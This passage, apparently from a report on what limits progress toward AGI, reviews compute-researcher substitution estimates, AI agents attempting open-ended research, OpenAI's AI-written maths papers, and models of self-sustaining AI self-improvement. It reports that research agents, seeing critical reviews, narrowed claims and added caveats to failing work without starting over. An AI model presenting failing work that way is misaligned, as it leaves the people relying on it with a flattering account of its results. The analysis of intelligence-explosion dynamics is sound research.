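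Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. When researchers' pay rises relative to the cost of compute, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute per researcher, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change that ratio. In their first model, a 1% rise in relative pay went with 2.58% more compute per researcher. That is an elasticity of 2.58, which would make research and compute good substitutes.

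Their second model estimates the elasticity at −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra research effort is useless without extra compute. The first model counts FLOP, while the second counts experiments close in size to the company's largest model. If the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth while the largest model grows to need a hundred times as many, an experiment at the frontier costs ten times as much. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout this period. In the first model, this was because they were switching to an input that had become cheap, whereas in the second they were paying more for an input they could not do without.

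Which model is right depends on how well small experiments predict results at large scale. µP is a case of theory replacing compute, because it made some small experiments much more informative. But the LSTM comparison suggests that a small test can badly underestimate a new design. So one model may be right for tuning a known method and another for discovering a new one.

The data are too weak to decide the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute in every company and every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the first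 model's estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line at 1. In the 2026 paper, Whitfill, Wu and seven co-authors call the pair's findings inconclusive.

### Whether AI can supply the missing ideas

A shortage of human insight would matter less if AI systems could do the research themselves, because laboratories could then turn compute into ideas. They would have to automate nearly all of the work, however. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers a laboratory in which AI can do a share α of the research tasks and people have to do the rest. If the elasticity between tasks is below 1, then even with unlimited compute, total research can't exceed

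1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the people would achieve alone. At σ = 0.5, a laboratory that automated half of its tasks could at most quadruple its research. With 90% automated, the ceiling would be 100 times, and with 99% it would be 10,000 times. It therefore matters a great deal which tasks are left for people.

AI systems are already good at research that a computer can score. According to Whitfill and Wu, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but still fail most of the harder debugging tasks.

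Choosing what to investigate is harder to score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, machine learning's main conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit to rent chips for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale.

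The papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty software, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the research was poor. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on one method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. One of the original authors called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

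Both agents also received critical reviews. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewing program did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They apparently had enough information to see that the work was failing but did not conclude that they should start again.

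Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. The authors may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results, so the failures were not limited to one model. But stronger models have appeared since, and some useful AI research needs less originality than a NeurIPS paper.

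Mathematics is a more favourable case because a proof is either valid or not. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem about what approximations computers can find quickly. The mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release have not endorsed the findings.

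The day after the papers' release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification, as reported in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the result is new or that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician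 says that as a journal editor he would have rejected one of them immediately.

If even a modest fraction of these results hold up, a machine can supply mathematical ideas that people had looked for and not found. That weakens the claim that AGI must wait for a human to produce the mathematics. However, people had already stated these problems, whereas a theory of how networks learn still lacks good definitions of terms such as "feature". A proof checker can't be used to determine whether a definition is the right one. Choosing one requires the kind of judgment that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking.

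Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. Outsiders would need to see the projects to know whether Claude chose the questions or carried out well-defined tasks on its own.

### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

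Even if AI makes researchers more productive, progress need not keep speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues ask how large the productivity gain would have to be for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In the past, about 15% more effective compute raised a model's score by one point. From recent growth rates, they assume that 15% more research effort makes algorithms 15% more efficient. A model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15% to produce the next point. If it raises productivity by less, each gain leads to a smaller one and the acceleration stops.

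Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point improvement in Anthropic's models raised its staff's productivity by 9%. The staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive after the models had improved by 16 points, and a 9% gain compounded 16 times gives a factor of about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably exaggerated. If productivity only doubled, the gain per point was about 4%. METR found that AI help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, which is closer to the lower figure, although productivity and the pace of improvement are different measures.

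The estimate is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, it was 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing, and their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But the threshold is also uncertain and could be higher than 15%. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now rising much faster than algorithmic efficiency, each extra unit of effort achieves less than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the threshold is higher.

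A loop of this kind could also run out of easy improvements. If two processes each use half of a laboratory's compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the total falls by half, and further work on that process saves nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making finished models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. If so, AI could speed up the engineering enormously without supplying a missing idea, unless the faster engineering happened to lead to it.

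Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more doubtful. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. He links his estimate to a model from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and all his co-authors belong, so the estimate isn't independent support for their conclusion. Naam still expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

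In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses a simple model to show that fast progress is not evidence that AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. He divides how much each improvement helps later research by how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. The effect fades if this ratio is below 1. Suppose a better model could raise research productivity by 10%, but only half of that gain survives testing and other delays, and the next improvement is 8% harder to find. The ratio is then 5/8, so the effect fades even if the laboratory's spending keeps progress fast. A group of laboratories can pass 1 together when none of them would alone. If two companies each have a ratio of 0.6 from their own improvements and gain another 0.5 from each other's, the combined ratio is 1.1.

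Burtsev's numbers are only illustrative, but his model suggests that new ideas would still matter even if AI did most of the research. In the model, improvements within one approach get harder to find as it nears its limits, and progress then stops accelerating. A major scientific advance could move those limits and let progress accelerate again.

### What researchers think limits progress

AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, has asked them to estimate how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade with only half as much of one input. The inputs are researchers' effort, cheaper computing, training data, funding and better algorithms. The question is close to this report's definition of a bottleneck. In 2016, 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences answered the survey. For the hardware version of the question, AI Impacts asked them to suppose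 that the cost of hardware had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, about half as far on a logarithmic scale. AI Impacts repeated the exercise in 2023 in a survey of 2,778 researchers.

The question is useful for comparing past inputs, but it has limits as a guide to AGI. It counts all better algorithms as one input, whether they came from a theorem or a lucky experiment. Respondents also have to halve one input while holding the others fixed, which may be impossible if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the best algorithms would have helped far less with less compute. And an input that mattered greatly up to 2023 may not be the one in short supply now.

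In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely. Most of them would therefore agree with the laboratory leaders who expect to need another breakthrough.

The survey is old for this field. The respondents had not seen GPT-6 Astra work out unfamiliar games, and many probably had more experience with ideas than with very large budgets, which few universities have. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague, so some respondents may have included reinforcement learning and harnesses, while others may have thought only of larger models and more text. Most importantly, respondents were not asked what else AGI would take. A researcher could have given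 the majority's answer while expecting a simple training trick to solve continual learning, waiting for a mathematical theory, or agreeing with Landgrebe and Smith that no machine will ever reach AGI.
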